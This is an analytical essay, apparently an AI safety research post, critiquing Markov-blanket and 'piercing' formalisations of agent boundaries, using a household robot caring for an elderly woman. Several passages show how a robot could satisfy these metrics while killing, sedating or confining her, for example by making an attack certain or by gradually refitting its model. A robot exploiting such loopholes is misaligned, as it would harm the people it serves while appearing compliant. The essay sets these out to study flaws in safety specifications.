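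Demski saw one solution, which was to use a model with a single variable for the woman's state at noon, wherever she is. A Markov blanket around that variable would stay with her as she moved. But whoever built the model would already have had to identify her, so they wouldn't need the blanket to do it.

John Wentworth replied that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow. A blanket can be any random variable given which the two sides are independent, including a complicated function of the physical state, and need not be a set of nodes in a graph. The temperature of the woman's skin is such a function. It has a value whether she is in the kitchen or the hall, even though one would measure different atoms in each place to find it. Demski agreed and added a note to his post saying that his argument had unnecessarily assumed that a blanket must relate neatly to a causal model. He had mainly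 been criticizing Critch, whose four parts were functions of the whole state from the start.

So the impossibility argument fails, but Wentworth's reply has its own problems. He himself raised the worry that if we don't know where the agent will be, we presumably don't know which function of the variables is its blanket either. He still thought that agents' boundaries are basically Markov blankets, but he granted that the simplest setup is missing something about "where the agent is". Demski, now on the other side, disagreed and argued that one can know that skin temperature, the light on the skin and so on form a blanket without knowing where the skin is.

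That seems right but incomplete. The function doesn't have to contain the woman's present address, but it does have to pick out her skin in any arrangement of matter that might come up, including when she is wearing gloves or sharing a sofa with her sister. For a robot, being able to compute that function is much the same as being able to recognise her. The statistics can then confirm that her skin screens off what is under it, but they don't give the robot the ability to recognise her.

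Demski raised the other drawback after talking to Eisenstat, who was only partly satisfied with Wentworth's reply. If a blanket is made of nodes in a causal graph, the arrows show its inputs and outputs. A blanket that is an arbitrary function of the physical state has no arrows of its own, but Critch needs inputs and outputs because his measures treat perception and action differently.

A textbook example from physics shows how far this freedom can lead. Two identical pendulums hang side by side with a weak spring between them. When one swings, the other soon starts to move, so the state of each helps to predict what the other will do next. For small swings their angles θ₁ and θ₂ obey

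θ₁″ = −aθ₁ − k(θ₁ − θ₂)

θ₂″ = −aθ₂ − k(θ₂ − θ₁)

where the double dash stands for acceleration, a depends on gravity and the length of the pendulums, and k depends on the spring. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

(θ₁ + θ₂)″ = −a(θ₁ + θ₂)

(θ₁ − θ₂)″ = −(a + 2k)(θ₁ − θ₂)

The sum of the two pendulums' angles and the difference between them evolve independently of each other, while the pendulums themselves affect each other. So if any function of the state will do, the two perfectly separate things in this system are the sum and the difference. Yet anyone who saw the system would say that the two things in it were the pendulums.

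Another participant in the discussion suggested using abstraction to bring causation back, by allowing only high-level variables for which an intervention on the high-level model corresponds to some intervention on the underlying physics, with matching results. This would restore causal arrows between the variables and rule out many arbitrary functions. It wouldn't rule out the sum and the difference, because we can change the sum alone by pushing both pendulums equally hard in the same direction. We presumably prefer the pendulums because they are compact lumps of matter that we can pick up and put in different rooms, which is a sensible reason but not a fact about conditional independence.

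### Finding agents in data

An algorithm might still be able to find the right blankets in practice, given a reasonable rule for choosing among them. Beck and Ramstead have tried to build one. They note that much of the work on the free energy principle either stipulates its blankets or assumes that a blanket consists of the same elements for as long as the object lasts. They think the second assumption excludes too much, since flames and waves move through matter and living things exchange matter with their surroundings. They think it also admits too much, since any arbitrary stretch of an unlit fuse would qualify as an object.

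Allowing blankets to move vastly increases the number of possible blankets. Finding blankets was already hard, because even the number of possible fixed blankets grows combinatorially with the number of components. Beck and Ramstead therefore add a principle of parsimony: the best way to divide a system into objects is the one that gives the simplest adequate description of how the whole system behaves.

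Beck and Ramstead's algorithm labels each small element of the system, at each moment, as part of an object's inside, its boundary or the environment. The labels may change over time, but an element can't move from the inside to the environment without passing through the boundary. The algorithm also fits a few hidden variables that summarise each part, and the variables for the inside and the environment can interact only through the boundary's variables. It alternates between improving the labels and improving the hidden variables. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each of four toy systems and kept the run that scored best on a measure that rewards fitting the data and penalises complexity.

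An older method that requires fixed blankets always found one object in Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging balls. That object was centred on the middle ball, however many balls were swinging. The new algorithm usually labelled the moving balls as the object and the nearly still ones as the environment, with balls briefly becoming boundary as they collided. Its next most common labelling had the still balls as the boundary, the balls swinging on one side as the object, and those on the other side as the environment. Beck and Ramstead point out that people see the toy both ways.

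In a simulated burning fuse, the algorithm picked out the flame as it travelled. In some runs it instead labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object, but these solutions scored worse. In the third system, the Lorenz attractor, a single point moves chaotically around two loops. The algorithm labelled the point "object" near one loop and "environment" near the other, so the object and its environment were the same point at different times.

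The last system, which comes closest to what the boundary proposal needs, is a simulation in which particles gather into something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane that later grows rotating arms. The algorithm allowed for up to eleven objects and found five: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. It gave the membrane a new label once the arms had grown, and eight particles switched repeatedly between nucleus, membrane and an intermediate label. These labels describe the simulation well, but they don't provide what a robot looking after a child would need to keep treating her as the same person while she grows.

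Beck and Ramstead say that good labels are useful for prediction and compression and don't need any deeper significance. They add that the current version of their method isn't reliable for prediction, partly because it assumes linear dynamics. Parsimony is also for the describer's benefit. The simplest adequate account of a busy hospital might treat each ward as a unit and the patients as its changing contents, but a robot shouldn't treat patients that way just because doing so makes the ward easier to predict.

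Gunnar Zarncke tried a more direct method in December 2025, on data from simulated controllers that share a simplified environment. His program first drops variables that hardly change. It groups the rest into clusters according to how much information they carry about one another, then tests whether each cluster has a blanket, allowing a small amount of leakage, ε. If the test fails, the program tries again with fewer clusters. Once the test succeeds, the program sorts the variables in each cluster into sensors, actuators and internal states.

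Zarncke found that the program soon merges two agents into one when they interact or share resources, and that it also merges agents that behave identically. Solar panels far apart come out as a single agent if they all respond to the sun in the same way. The program is working correctly, because such agents aren't independent of each other, but both results are a problem for anyone who wants to protect people. A couple who have shared a house for fifty years interact constantly. With a small ε the robot would presumably find one agent in that house, and with a larger ε it might find two. Zarncke also points out that we usually can't observe what goes on inside a person, so the data for the test would be missing in the cases that matter most.

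A rival approach tests for agency by intervening instead of looking for a blanket. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. If someone rewires the kitchen so that the kettle switch turns on the radio, the woman will soon use another switch. The rock on her windowsill and a flame will both go on as before, whatever anyone rewires. This test reflects the idea that clause (d) was meant to capture, that agents act as they do because of the effects of their actions. It is also close to how people ordinarily check whether something is alive, by prodding it to see if it moves away.

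The test needs interventions, or a causal model good enough to predict their results, so a passive record of who did what isn't enough. A robot that found people by experimenting on them would commit some of the acts the norm is meant to prevent. More importantly, the test detects agency, so a chess program that retrains when the rules change would pass, while a patient under anaesthetic would fail throughout the operation.

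### From agents to the ones that matter

Davidad wants the robot to protect the boundaries of moral patients. The easiest way to judge whether the statistical definition can find these boundaries is to look at examples. The middle columns of the table below give rough verdicts on whether each example is screened off from its surroundings and whether it maintains its own boundary, as clause (d) requires. The last column gives what people commonly think about protecting it for its own sake.

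| | Screened off? | Keeps itself going? | Worth protecting for its own sake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | yes, by its membrane | yes | hardly anyone thinks so |
| Tumour | partly; it shares the patient's blood | yes | no |
| Friendship | loosely | while both friends want it to | only the friends are |
| Company | fairly well | yes | disputed |
| Nation | loosely | yes | disputed |
| Foetus | partly; it depends on the mother's body | partly | deeply disputed |
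| AI system | often very well | depends on how it is built | nobody knows |

The bacterium, Lakin's example of something with a membrane to respect, fits the definition best, but people generally consider its boundary the least important, and nobody thinks the woman should stop washing her hands to protect it.

A tumour is a worse problem for the definition, because its cells have their own membranes, and many tumours get blood vessels to grow towards them and hide from the immune system, which comes quite close to defending a boundary. Under davidad's plan, an AI would probably have no grounds to cure a cancer anyway. If every boundary mattered just because it was a boundary, the AI would also have a reason to protect the tumour from the surgeon.

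Friendships raise the question of who is wronged when a boundary is violated. Two friends who confide mainly in each other form a system with an inside of sorts, and if the robot reads their letters, it gets at that inside by an improper route. Most people would say the robot has wronged the two friends, but not that it has also wronged the friendship. And if one friend gets bored and stops writing, the boundary around the pair disappears without anyone having violated it.

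Companies and nations are harder cases, and davidad includes them only with a "perhaps". A company has doors, passwords and a payroll, and it replaces its staff much as a body replaces its cells. Someone who steals its files has wronged somebody, but philosophers disagree about whether that is the company itself or the people who own it and work there. A complete record of the information that passed in and out of the building would not settle the disagreement. The same is true of a nation and its citizens, though far more depends on the answer.

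We can draw two correct boundaries around a foetus, one inside the other. The foetus has its own circulation and gets oxygen, nutrients and some drugs through the placenta, so we can draw a boundary around it with the placenta as the main point of entry. We can also draw one around the pregnant woman, so that the foetus belongs to her viscera and most outside influences reach it through her body. The statistics allow both boundaries, but they don't determine whether the foetus is a part of her, a second patient or something in between. Two people could therefore agree about all the information that crosses the placenta and still disagree about abortion.

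Giving tighter boundaries more protection would go wrong with AI systems. A program on a server that receives all its inputs through one channel and sends all its outputs through another leaks far less than any human being, so the household robot's software might rank above the woman. Engineers who correct the software's faults by changing its internal settings directly would count as infiltrating it.

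Beck and Ramstead's way of classifying objects raises a further difficulty. They count two systems as the same type if their boundaries behave in the same way over time, whatever is going on inside them. Suppose a program could exchange messages exactly as the woman does. If we count only the text line as the boundary, she and the program are objects of the same type. Yet many people would say that what we owe to the program depends on whether it has any experiences, and Beck and Ramstead deliberately classify objects without regard to what is inside them. Critch's measures do take account of the viscera, but only insofar as they help to predict what comes next.

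So the list of protected parties has to come from somewhere else. The simplest option is to name humans outright, as Lakin does in his definition and davidad nearly does. This excludes the bacterium, the tumour and the company. People agree about who is human in almost every case they meet, and a robot can learn to recognise humans from pictures, as machines already do. Naming humans gives up some of Critch's programme but keeps his main aim, which was to use terms that parties with different interests could check. But the blanket then plays no part in choosing whom to protect, and only helps the robot find the edge of a person it has already identified. The approach also leaves out animals, doesn't settle the case of the foetus, and would exclude an AI system that turned out to have experiences.

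A more inclusive answer would be to protect every boundary but give some of them much more weight. On common estimates, tens of trillions of bacteria live in and on a human body, so each would need less than one part in tens of trillions of the woman's weight. Otherwise, together they would outweigh her, and the robot would have to withhold antibiotics. The blankets don't determine these weights. Weighting by tightness would put the server ahead of the woman, and weighting by self-maintenance may put a healthy bacterium ahead of a patient on a ventilator. Weighting by the capacity to suffer is much more plausible, but then the robot needs a theory of who can suffer and how much, which is the sort of contested moral question that boundaries were supposed to let it put off.

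One could also let people say for themselves what falls within their boundaries. This works well for details. The woman can say that her hearing aid, wheelchair and diary are part of her and that the newspaper isn't, so it no longer matters which factoring leaks less. But somebody has to decide whose declarations count, and babies and dogs can't make any. Claims also need a limit, or a neighbour could declare the whole street to be part of him. Relying on declarations also puts preferences back near the foundations, where Critch didn't want them.

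Existing law already addresses many of these questions. It defines who counts as a person and from when, for which purposes a company counts as one, and how far the protection of someone's body extends to her home, letters and medical records. Courts settle doubtful cases, and the robot's makers have to obey the law anyway. But the law varies from country to country and has sometimes been monstrous. Where it treated enslaved people as property, a robot that took its list of boundaries from the law would have protected the owner's fence and returned anyone who escaped over it.

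A mixture of approaches is probably most workable for a robot in somebody's home. Its makers would specify that it must protect humans, follow the law in doubtful cases as long as the law never excludes a human from protection, and let the woman decide about her hearing aid. Markov blankets could still help to locate her boundary and detect influences that reach her by an unusual route. But the robot would have to start from the person, rather than work towards the person from the boundary as Critch hoped.

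## Whether leaked information measures wrongful interference

Suppose the robot's makers have solved the problem of finding boundaries, so it knows to protect the elderly woman and which variables make up her viscera, perceptions and actions. Under the one-line definition in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, it should then count any infiltration as a violation. Lakin gave the hypothesis behind this definition in a passage he later cut from the post: "most (if not all) instances of active harm from AI" are forceful violations of the causal separation between humans and their environment. His example for the physical boundary was murder, so murder is a fair test of whether counting bits of leaked information measures wrongful interference.

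### What a killing scores

Because mutual information is symmetric, we can read infiltration backwards, as how much the woman's next inner state and actions would reveal about the environment to someone who already knows her viscera and boundary. Nobody can lose more uncertainty than they had to begin with. Therefore

infiltration at time t ≤ H(Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ),

where the right-hand side is the uncertainty about the environment that remains once the viscera and boundary are known. Critch doesn't discuss this bound in his post, but it follows from his formula, and so do the cases below.

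Suppose an attacker strikes the woman during a given time step with probability q, and nothing else about the environment is uncertain. The attack always kills her, and nothing in her senses or inside her hints at it beforehand. If he doesn't strike, she survives. An onlooker who knows her state but not the attacker's has H(q) bits of uncertainty about whether he will strike, and learning a moment later whether she is alive removes all of it. So infiltration is exactly H(q).

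The leaked information is about 0.08 bits at q = 0.01, rises to 1 bit at q = 0.5, and falls back to 0.08 bits at q = 0.99. At q = 1 the killing is certain and the leak is zero, because an onlooker who was already certain of it learns nothing by looking at the attacker. A device that tosses a fair coin to decide whether to nudge one molecule in her liver to the left or to the right scores 1 bit, even though it has no effect on her health.

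If a robot ordered to keep infiltration low had a 50% chance of killing a person, it could lower infiltration as much by raising that chance to 99% as by cutting it to 1%. It could also let her see the attack coming. If her eyes register at each step whether the robot is about to strike, her perceptions already contain all the information the environment would add, so infiltration is zero however likely the attack is.

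In ordinary human life no killing is ever quite certain in advance, but a robot may be very predictable, especially to itself. If it computes infiltration from its own plans, it will assign a probability close to 1 to anything it has firmly decided to do. Routine also makes its actions predictable. Suppose the robot sedates a woman through an implant at eight every evening. An onlooker can tell that it is eight from her body clock or the clock on the wall, so knowing the state of the implant adds nothing to the prediction that she is about to fall asleep.

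### Bits and harm

The problem also arises when outcomes are uncertain. Conditional mutual information depends only on how probable the states are, not on what it is like to be in them. If we swap the labels "alive" and "dead" in the attack, every figure stays the same. A device that kills a healthy woman with probability one half therefore infiltrates her by 1 bit, the same amount as a device that saves a dying woman with probability one half.

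The number of bits also depends on how much detail is uncertain, which has little to do with how much damage anyone does. Dozens of cosmic-ray particles pass through a person's body every second, and each one disturbs some molecules. Critch's definition of viscera includes every physical detail of a person's insides, so a second of this background radiation probably contributes more bits than a killing that depends on a coin toss. Any cap on infiltration loose enough to permit the radiation would permit the killing too.

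The measure could leave out the molecules and count only the variables that matter, such as whether her heart is beating and what she believes. This would help a good deal with the cosmic rays, but choosing those variables requires at least a rough theory of a person's welfare. Even with the right variables, restarting her heart can score as high on it as stopping it.

### Which act, and whose

Infiltration is an average over possible histories, so in the example it is the same on the day the attacker strikes as on the days he stays home. To determine whether a particular event violated her boundary, the robot needs a value for that event.

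Information theorists have such figures. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, work with transfer entropy, which is the amount that one variable's present state adds to a prediction of another's next state, beyond what the second variable's own past already provides. This is a close relative of infiltration. They also use a local version, which gives a value for each single observation. Carried over to the woman, it would be

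log₂ [ P(next state | V, A, P, E) / P(next state | V, A, P) ].

If the attacker strikes when q was 0.01, this comes to log₂(1/0.01), or 6.6 bits, while an uneventful moment scores about 0.01 bits. This is an improvement, since the killing now stands out from uneventful moments. But the local figure only measures the event's surprise, which *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* describes as high for rare events and zero for certain ones. A harmless event of the same rarity also scores 6.6 bits. Someone also has to supply q. The killing scores about 27 bits if the robot uses the frequency of such killings among people in general, say one in a hundred million, but zero if it uses its own settled intention.

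Identifying who interfered is even harder. Critch's formula groups everybody except the woman into a single variable, E. We can split E into one part for each person and measure how much each part contributes, but the separate results may not make sense on their own. Suppose two carers each control a switch connected to a pump inside her body, which releases a sedative whenever the switches are in different positions. Each carer sets a switch by tossing a fair coin. Knowing the position of one switch doesn't help predict whether she will be sedated, but knowing both is enough to predict it with certainty. Whichever carer we consider first therefore contributes 0 bits, and the other contributes 1 bit.

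James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) argue in *Information Flows?* that transfer entropy credits a particular source with influences that can't be localised there, and that it can both overestimate flow and underestimate influence. Assigning half a bit to each carer would leave out what an investigator would want to know, such as whether one carer knew about the pump while the other thought he was turning on a lamp.

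A related problem arises when one party passes on what another has decided. Suppose a burglar takes control of the robot and uses it to move the woman's arm. The last causal step, from the robot to her nerves, is the same as if the robot had chosen the movement itself. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) criticizes several established measures of causal influence for not distinguishing between what a variable inherits from its causes and what originates in it. Its proposed measure makes that distinction, so it could help trace the movement back to the burglar, but the robot could not use it to determine whether he had done anything wrong.

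### Holding the decision rule fixed

Critch's full definition handles the certain killing better than Lakin's summary of it does, because it also includes the description error of a decision rule. This helps if we fix the rule in advance, based on what the victim is normally like. It doesn't help if we can choose the rule afterwards, because the rule "she dies now" fits a certain killing perfectly.

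Let the fixed rule give her a one-in-a-million chance of dying in the next ten minutes, which is roughly right for a woman in her early eighties. With the Kullback–Leibler version of description error, the figures for the unseen attack are:

| Probability of attack | Infiltration (bits) | Misfit (bits) | Description error (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
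| 1 | 0 | 19.9 | 19.9 |

The error now rises steadily with the probability of the attack, as it should. At q = 1, all of the error is misfit. The repair works because it adds a standard for how the woman ordinarily behaves, which conditional independence doesn't provide.

Computer security has a close parallel. In *Quantification of integrity* (2014), Clarkson and Schneider define *contamination* as the amount of untrusted information that reaches a program's trusted outputs, which is much like infiltration. They also define *program suppression* as the amount of information about the correct output that is lost because of attackers and programming errors. Chothia, Novakovic and Singh explain in *Automatically calculating quantitative integrity measures for imperative programs* (2015) that both kinds of measure are based on conditional mutual information and entropy. Unlike contamination,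 suppression requires a correct output to compare with. A program can have one because somebody decided what the program was for, but nobody has written such a specification for the woman, and a decision rule only predicts what she will do.

The error is therefore a limited measure of harm. Suppose she is deaf, and the rule gives her a one-in-a-million chance of hearing again in the next ten minutes. Restoring her hearing would then add the same 19.9 bits as killing her. A patient in her last hours may have a one-in-eight chance of dying in the next ten minutes. Killing that patient would add only 3 bits, although both killings would legally be murder.

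The error also depends on the choice of rule. If the robot has sedated the woman since the day it arrived and then fits a rule to its own records, the rule will describe a sedated woman, and further sedation will produce hardly any error. Davidad's notion of piercing is meant to address this by comparing how good the predictions are with how good they would otherwise have been.

The robot also can't tell from a high error what caused it. If her state already made a fatal stroke certain, the figures are the same as for the certain killing. To tell the two apart, the robot has to know whether she would have lived if the attacker had stayed at home.

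### Intervening instead of watching

Whether one agent interfered with another is a question about causes. Lizier and Prokopenko distinguish how much knowing a source's state helps predict an outcome from how much changing that state would alter the outcome. Infiltration, as Critch defines it, measures the first.

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, offer a measure for the causal question, which they call information flow. They compare it to tracking water in a river by adding dye, though they warn that the comparison is imperfect because, unlike flows of water, flows of information don't simply add up. Let X be the woman's next inner state and actions, and let Z stand for her present viscera and boundary together. A hat over a value means that someone has set it by intervening, instead of merely observing it. For each setting z, the flow from the environment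 is

Σₑ p(e | ẑ) Σₓ p(x | ê, ẑ) log₂ [ p(x | ê, ẑ) / p̄(x | ẑ) ],

where p̄(x | ẑ) is the average of p(x | ê, ẑ) over the environment's states, weighted by p(e | ẑ). Averaging over z gives the total. The formula has the same shape as conditional mutual information, with interventions in place of observations.

One of their examples shows what this adds. Two variables start out opposite, one at 0 and the other at 1, with a coin toss deciding which is which. In one version, each copies the other at every step. In the other, each flips its own value regardless of the other. Both versions produce the same record, with each variable alternating between 0 and 1. If one variable is the woman's inner state and the other is a machine's, the machine completely determines her next state in the copying version and has no influence on her in the flipping version. Infiltration is zero in both, since her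 present state already reveals the machine's, but information flow is 1 bit in the first and 0 in the second.

The same method also detects leaks that infiltration misses when perceptions and environment are correlated. In the earlier example, the woman's next inner state copied the environment directly a tenth of the time, yet infiltration fell from 0.05 bits to zero as her perceptions came to match the environment. If we set her perceptions by intervention and let the environment take its usual values, the two no longer have to match, and information flow stays at 0.05 bits however closely they matched before.

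But intervening in this way still gives a flow of zero when the killing is certain. Ay and Polani weight the environment's states by how often they actually occur, so if the attacker always strikes, there is only one state to consider. In *Quantifying causal influences* (2012), Janzing and colleagues instead measure the strength of a causal arrow by cutting it, feeding the receiving end an independent signal with the same frequencies as before, and calculating how far the result departs from the original. If the attacker always strikes, the substitute signal is also always "strike", so cutting the arrow makes no difference.

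*Quantifying causal influences* also considers *channel capacity*, the largest mutual information obtainable by varying the source while leaving the mechanism alone. In the attack example, capacity is 1 bit whatever q is, since someone who controlled whether the attacker strikes could send one bit through whether the woman lives. The paper prefers ordinary mutual information, on the ground that it better reflects the effect of frequently observed changes. For a safety norm, capacity may be the better measure, because a robot ought to know about a lethal mechanism before anyone has used it.

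Capacity, though, is the same whether the attacker strikes or has never wanted to, and a bread knife in the kitchen gives every visitor a good deal of capacity. It measures what people could do to the woman, so it might help a robot decide which connections to her body are too dangerous to build, but it doesn't show whether anyone has violated her boundary. The liver-molecule device also has a capacity of 1 bit.

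Researchers who agree that interventions are needed still disagree about how to count bits of causal influence. Janzing and colleagues argue that both transfer entropy and information flow fail their postulates in simple networks of three variables or fewer. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (Ay, 2021) traces much of the problem to conditioning on distinctions that don't belong to the channel in question. All of the measures need a causal model or experiments, and none of them distinguishes a change for the worse from an equally large change for the better. These shared limits matter more for the boundary proposal than the disagreement over which measure to use.

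### When observation is enough

Critch may already have some of the causal information that these measures require, because his variables describe the complete state of the world and so include everything that influences both the woman and the attacker. For any combination of states that actually occurs, the observed probabilities of what happens next are therefore the same as they would be if someone had set the world to that combination.

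The remaining difference is in the combinations that never occur. Lizier and Prokopenko give the example of a short circuit that causes a fire when there is something inflammable nearby. Someone who has only observed the short circuit in those conditions when another source of fire was also present can't infer from the record that the short circuit matters. Similarly, a robot that has never seen anyone give the woman ten times her usual dose of a sedative has no statistics on the effects, so it needs to know some pharmacology to predict them.

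Where the record is rich enough, a measure based on observation can come very close to the causal flow. Lizier and Prokopenko studied a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and update by a fixed rule from their own state and their two neighbours'. In the rule they examined, the causal flow from a cell to the neighbour on its right averaged 0.523 bits. Transfer entropy that took account of the other neighbour and one step of the cell's own past was 0.521 bits. With sixteen steps of the past, it dropped to 0.193 bits. Much of the row repeats a pattern, so a cell's own history is enough to predict what it does next, even though changing its neighbour would have changed the outcome. The same happens in the example of the eight o'clock sedative, where a regular interference adds less to the prediction the more of her own past the woman's state preserves.

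A household robot records only part of the state of the world, so a hidden common cause can mislead it. Suppose that on high-pollen days the woman gets a headache and her neighbour shuts his window, and the robot records the headache and the window but not the pollen. If both happen on every high-pollen day and on no others, and half of all days are high-pollen days, the window gives 1 bit of information about the headache beyond what the robot's record of her senses gives. By Lakin's definition, the robot would conclude that something was infiltrating her and would mainly suspect the neighbour, even though his window has no effect on her headache.

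Influences can also cancel out. Ay and Polani describe a network in which one cause acts on an outcome by two routes that always offset each other, so the outcome never varies. Suppose someone injects the woman with a stimulant and a sedative, always together and in doses that balance exactly. A robot that monitors only her alertness sees no change and finds no information passing from the syringe to her. If it held the sedative constant, it would find a full bit passing from the stimulant to her alertness.

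Whether an incomplete measurement can suggest a false leak depends on which part of the system lacks detail. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* (2026) tests for a blanket in a simulation of chemical spots that grow and divide. It defines the blanket as the net flow of two chemicals across a spot's edge, and estimates how much the inside and outside still reveal about each other once that flow is known. Such estimates get much worse as the number of variables grows, so it uses summaries of the inside and outside instead of the full chemical fields. With the blanket fixed, discarding detail about the two sides can hide a leak but can't create one. A false leak can appear when detail about the blanket itself is missing, as when an onlooker fails to record the pitch of the kettle's whistle. A robot with poor information about the woman's senses should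 therefore expect false alarms.

*Inferring latent structures via information inequalities* (2014) derives minimum strengths for direct causal links from observed entropies, even when there are hidden common causes. If the observed dependence is stronger than the hidden causes allowed for could produce, some of it must come from direct influence. The robot could use this to raise an alarm, provided that its makers have some idea of which sorts of hidden causes to allow for. But the result is only a lower limit, so a low or zero value is no evidence that the woman is safe.

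The robot is best placed to judge its own acts. It might notice that she is often unwell after it gives her a painkiller, when it gives her one because she is already unwell. If it bases its decisions only on things it records, it can compare occasions when those things were the same but its acts differed. More generally, *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification* explains that observational data are enough to calculate a causal effect when one has measured a suitable set of other variables to adjust for. The robot could then estimate what would probably happen to her after each act open to it, without experimenting on her. To say that an act interferes with her, it would still need to choose what to compare the act with, and doing nothing is not always the right comparison. For example, if she depends on the robot to bring her insulin, she may die if it does nothing.

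## Interference defined by comparison with what would otherwise have happened

Davidad's definition of piercing compares what an act does to a person with what would otherwise have happened to her. He gave it in January 2024, in the discussion under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*. A reader had asked whether someone's membrane would be pierced by acts such as distracting her by talking, keeping a cure from her, or encasing her house in concrete while she was inside.

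### Two comparisons

On davidad's account, a boundary divides up a causal model and not physical space. The model leaves out most of the detail in a fuller physical model of the world. The full model might track every object in the woman's flat and every cell in her body, while the simple one has variables for what she wants, what she hears and where she walks. Her boundary shows up as arrows that the simple model lacks. What she wants next may depend on what she wanted before and on what she perceives, but no arrow runs to it directly from a syringe. (In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he also calls the single clock in the current formalism inadequate, and says he would rather order events by which of them can cause which.)

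An act pierces the boundary if it causes the simple model, here called the closed model, to predict worse. Davidad measures the closed model's error relative to the best model that divides the same variables in the same way but may draw arrows across the boundary wherever they help, here called the open model. To find out whether the act causes the error, one runs the full physical model with and without the act. The closed model can't be used for this because it can't represent what a syringe does.

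Davidad doesn't write down a formula, but his wording amounts to

piercing = (closed error − open error, with the act) − (closed error − open error, without it).

If the errors are measured in bits and the open model is as good as its variables allow, each bracketed expression is a description error in Critch's sense.

Subtracting the open model's error removes ordinary unpredictability. Suppose the robot gives the woman a die and she starts rolling it to choose among six walks. Each walk then adds about 2.6 bits to the closed model's error, even if that model accounts for her new habit. It adds the same amount to the open model's error, because nothing in her surroundings reveals the roll in advance, so the gift doesn't count as piercing her boundary.

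Subtracting the description error that would have occurred without the act distinguishes a killing from a stroke that was bound to happen, which the description error alone couldn't do. If the woman would otherwise have lived, an attack certain to kill her adds the full 19.9 bits from the earlier example. If she was about to die of a stroke anyway, the closed model fails just as badly without the attacker, so the attack adds nothing. This clearly improves on infiltration, but curing her deafness overnight could still pierce her boundary as much as murdering her would.

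### The house in concrete

Davidad answered that encasing the house would probably be piercing, because people can typically walk to the nearby streets. Suppose the closed model gives the woman a 0.95 chance of reaching the street when she tries, and neither model can predict the occasional failures. Both models then have an average log loss of 0.29 bits per attempt, so the difference between them is zero. Once the robot has walled her in, she fails every time, and the closed model's loss on each failure is −log₂ 0.05, or about 4.3 bits. The open model has an arrow from the concrete to where she ends up, so it predicts each failure with certainty and its loss is zero. The concrete therefore pierces her boundary by 4.3 bits per attempt.

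Lakin (2024), in *Agent membranes and causal distance*, measures piercing by infiltration, and by that measure the concrete hardly pierces the woman's membrane. She perceives it through her eyes and hands, as she would any wall. The post even gives some reason to think that the concrete makes her safer, since it describes physical or causal distance from threats as a way for agents to protect themselves. Lakin also says that an agent tends to live when it can control how it and its environment affect each other, and the woman has lost much of that control. Infiltration doesn't measure this loss, so davidad's definition handles the case better.

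It does so only if the models treat the woman's location as part of her active boundary. The concrete then affects her location by a forbidden arrow, and the closed model becomes inaccurate. If her location is instead part of the environment, an arrow to it from the concrete doesn't cross the boundary. The closed model can include that arrow, so there is no piercing. Davidad mentions an "abstraction of typical human spatial positions" without saying whether those positions belong to the boundary or the environment. Including them in the boundary allows the definition to cover imprisonment, but it will then also cover a van parked across her gate.

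The 4.3 bits also depend on her trying to leave. A robot could wall her in every night while she slept and clear the concrete away by morning, and the closed model's predictions would never be wrong. Davidad could reply that a causal model also predicts what would happen if she tried, and that its error should include errors in those predictions. This seems right, since his answer was about people's ability to move around and not just about where they usually are. But someone would have to decide how much weight to give attempts she will never make.

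Davidad points out that adding more concrete around a person who is already effectively imprisoned creates no further error. The closed model already loses 4.3 bits at each of her attempts, which fail with or without a second wall. This doesn't always permit the robot to add one, because the comparison continues into the future. If rescuers would have broken through the first wall on Friday and the second delays them until Sunday, the second wall pierces her boundary for two days.

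A harder case arises when two robots each build a wall on the same morning, trapping a woman inside. If either robot had stayed away, the other's wall would still have trapped her. By this definition, neither robot has violated her boundary, even though she was free before they built the walls.

### A model that gets used to it

A robot that learns from experience will presumably update its model of the woman, which creates a way round the definition. Suppose the robot gradually tightens the spring on her front door, so that her chance of getting out falls by 0.05 a month, from 0.95 to zero. The open model includes the spring's tightness, so it always gives the current chance. The table shows the closed model's loss relative to the open model, in bits per attempt, first if the closed model keeps its original figure of 0.95, and then if the robot refits it every month to the month before.

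| Month | Her chance of reaching the street | Original model | Refitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 0.007 |
| 19 | 0 | 4.3 | 0.07 |
| 20 onwards | 0 | 4.3 | 0 |

The refitted model always loses less than a tenth of a bit per attempt, and from the twentieth month it predicts that the woman will stay in. If it gives her a 1% chance of going out, it loses 6.6 bits on the day a visitor loosens the spring and she walks out. By this measure, freeing her is a worse violation than walling her in was.

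Keeping the original model also causes a problem. If she becomes too frail to reach the street by herself and the model still gives her a 0.95 chance of getting there, it will be wrong at every attempt whatever the robot does, so the robot can lock the door without adding any error. One could instead refit the model to the life she would be leading if the robot had never arrived. That is feasible for the first few months, but after ten years it is guesswork, and a child raised by robots has no such life to refer to.

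Davidad's wording suggests fitting the model to typical humans instead of to the confined woman. One robot confining one woman can't change what is typical, but a million robots of the same make might, so much depends on how "typical" is defined.

### What the robot would otherwise have done

The definition also requires deciding what counts as the course of events without the act, and the verdict in a given case can depend heavily on that decision. When asked whether it would be piercing to keep a cure from a dying person, Davidad wrote "Definitely not", because "Omission of beneficial actions is not a counterfactual impact."

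This holds if the comparison is with the robot doing nothing, because withholding the cure *is* doing nothing. But take the woman who depends on the robot for her insulin. Suppose the closed model gives her a one-in-ten-thousand chance of dying on any given day, and one morning the robot stays on its charger and she dies. The robot has made no difference compared with inaction, but it has added about 13 bits compared with its usual round. The definition of piercing doesn't specify which comparison to use, so davidad's verdict on omissions needs a separate rationale. *Safety first* offers the rationale that safety requires only that actively harmful outcomes don't occur.

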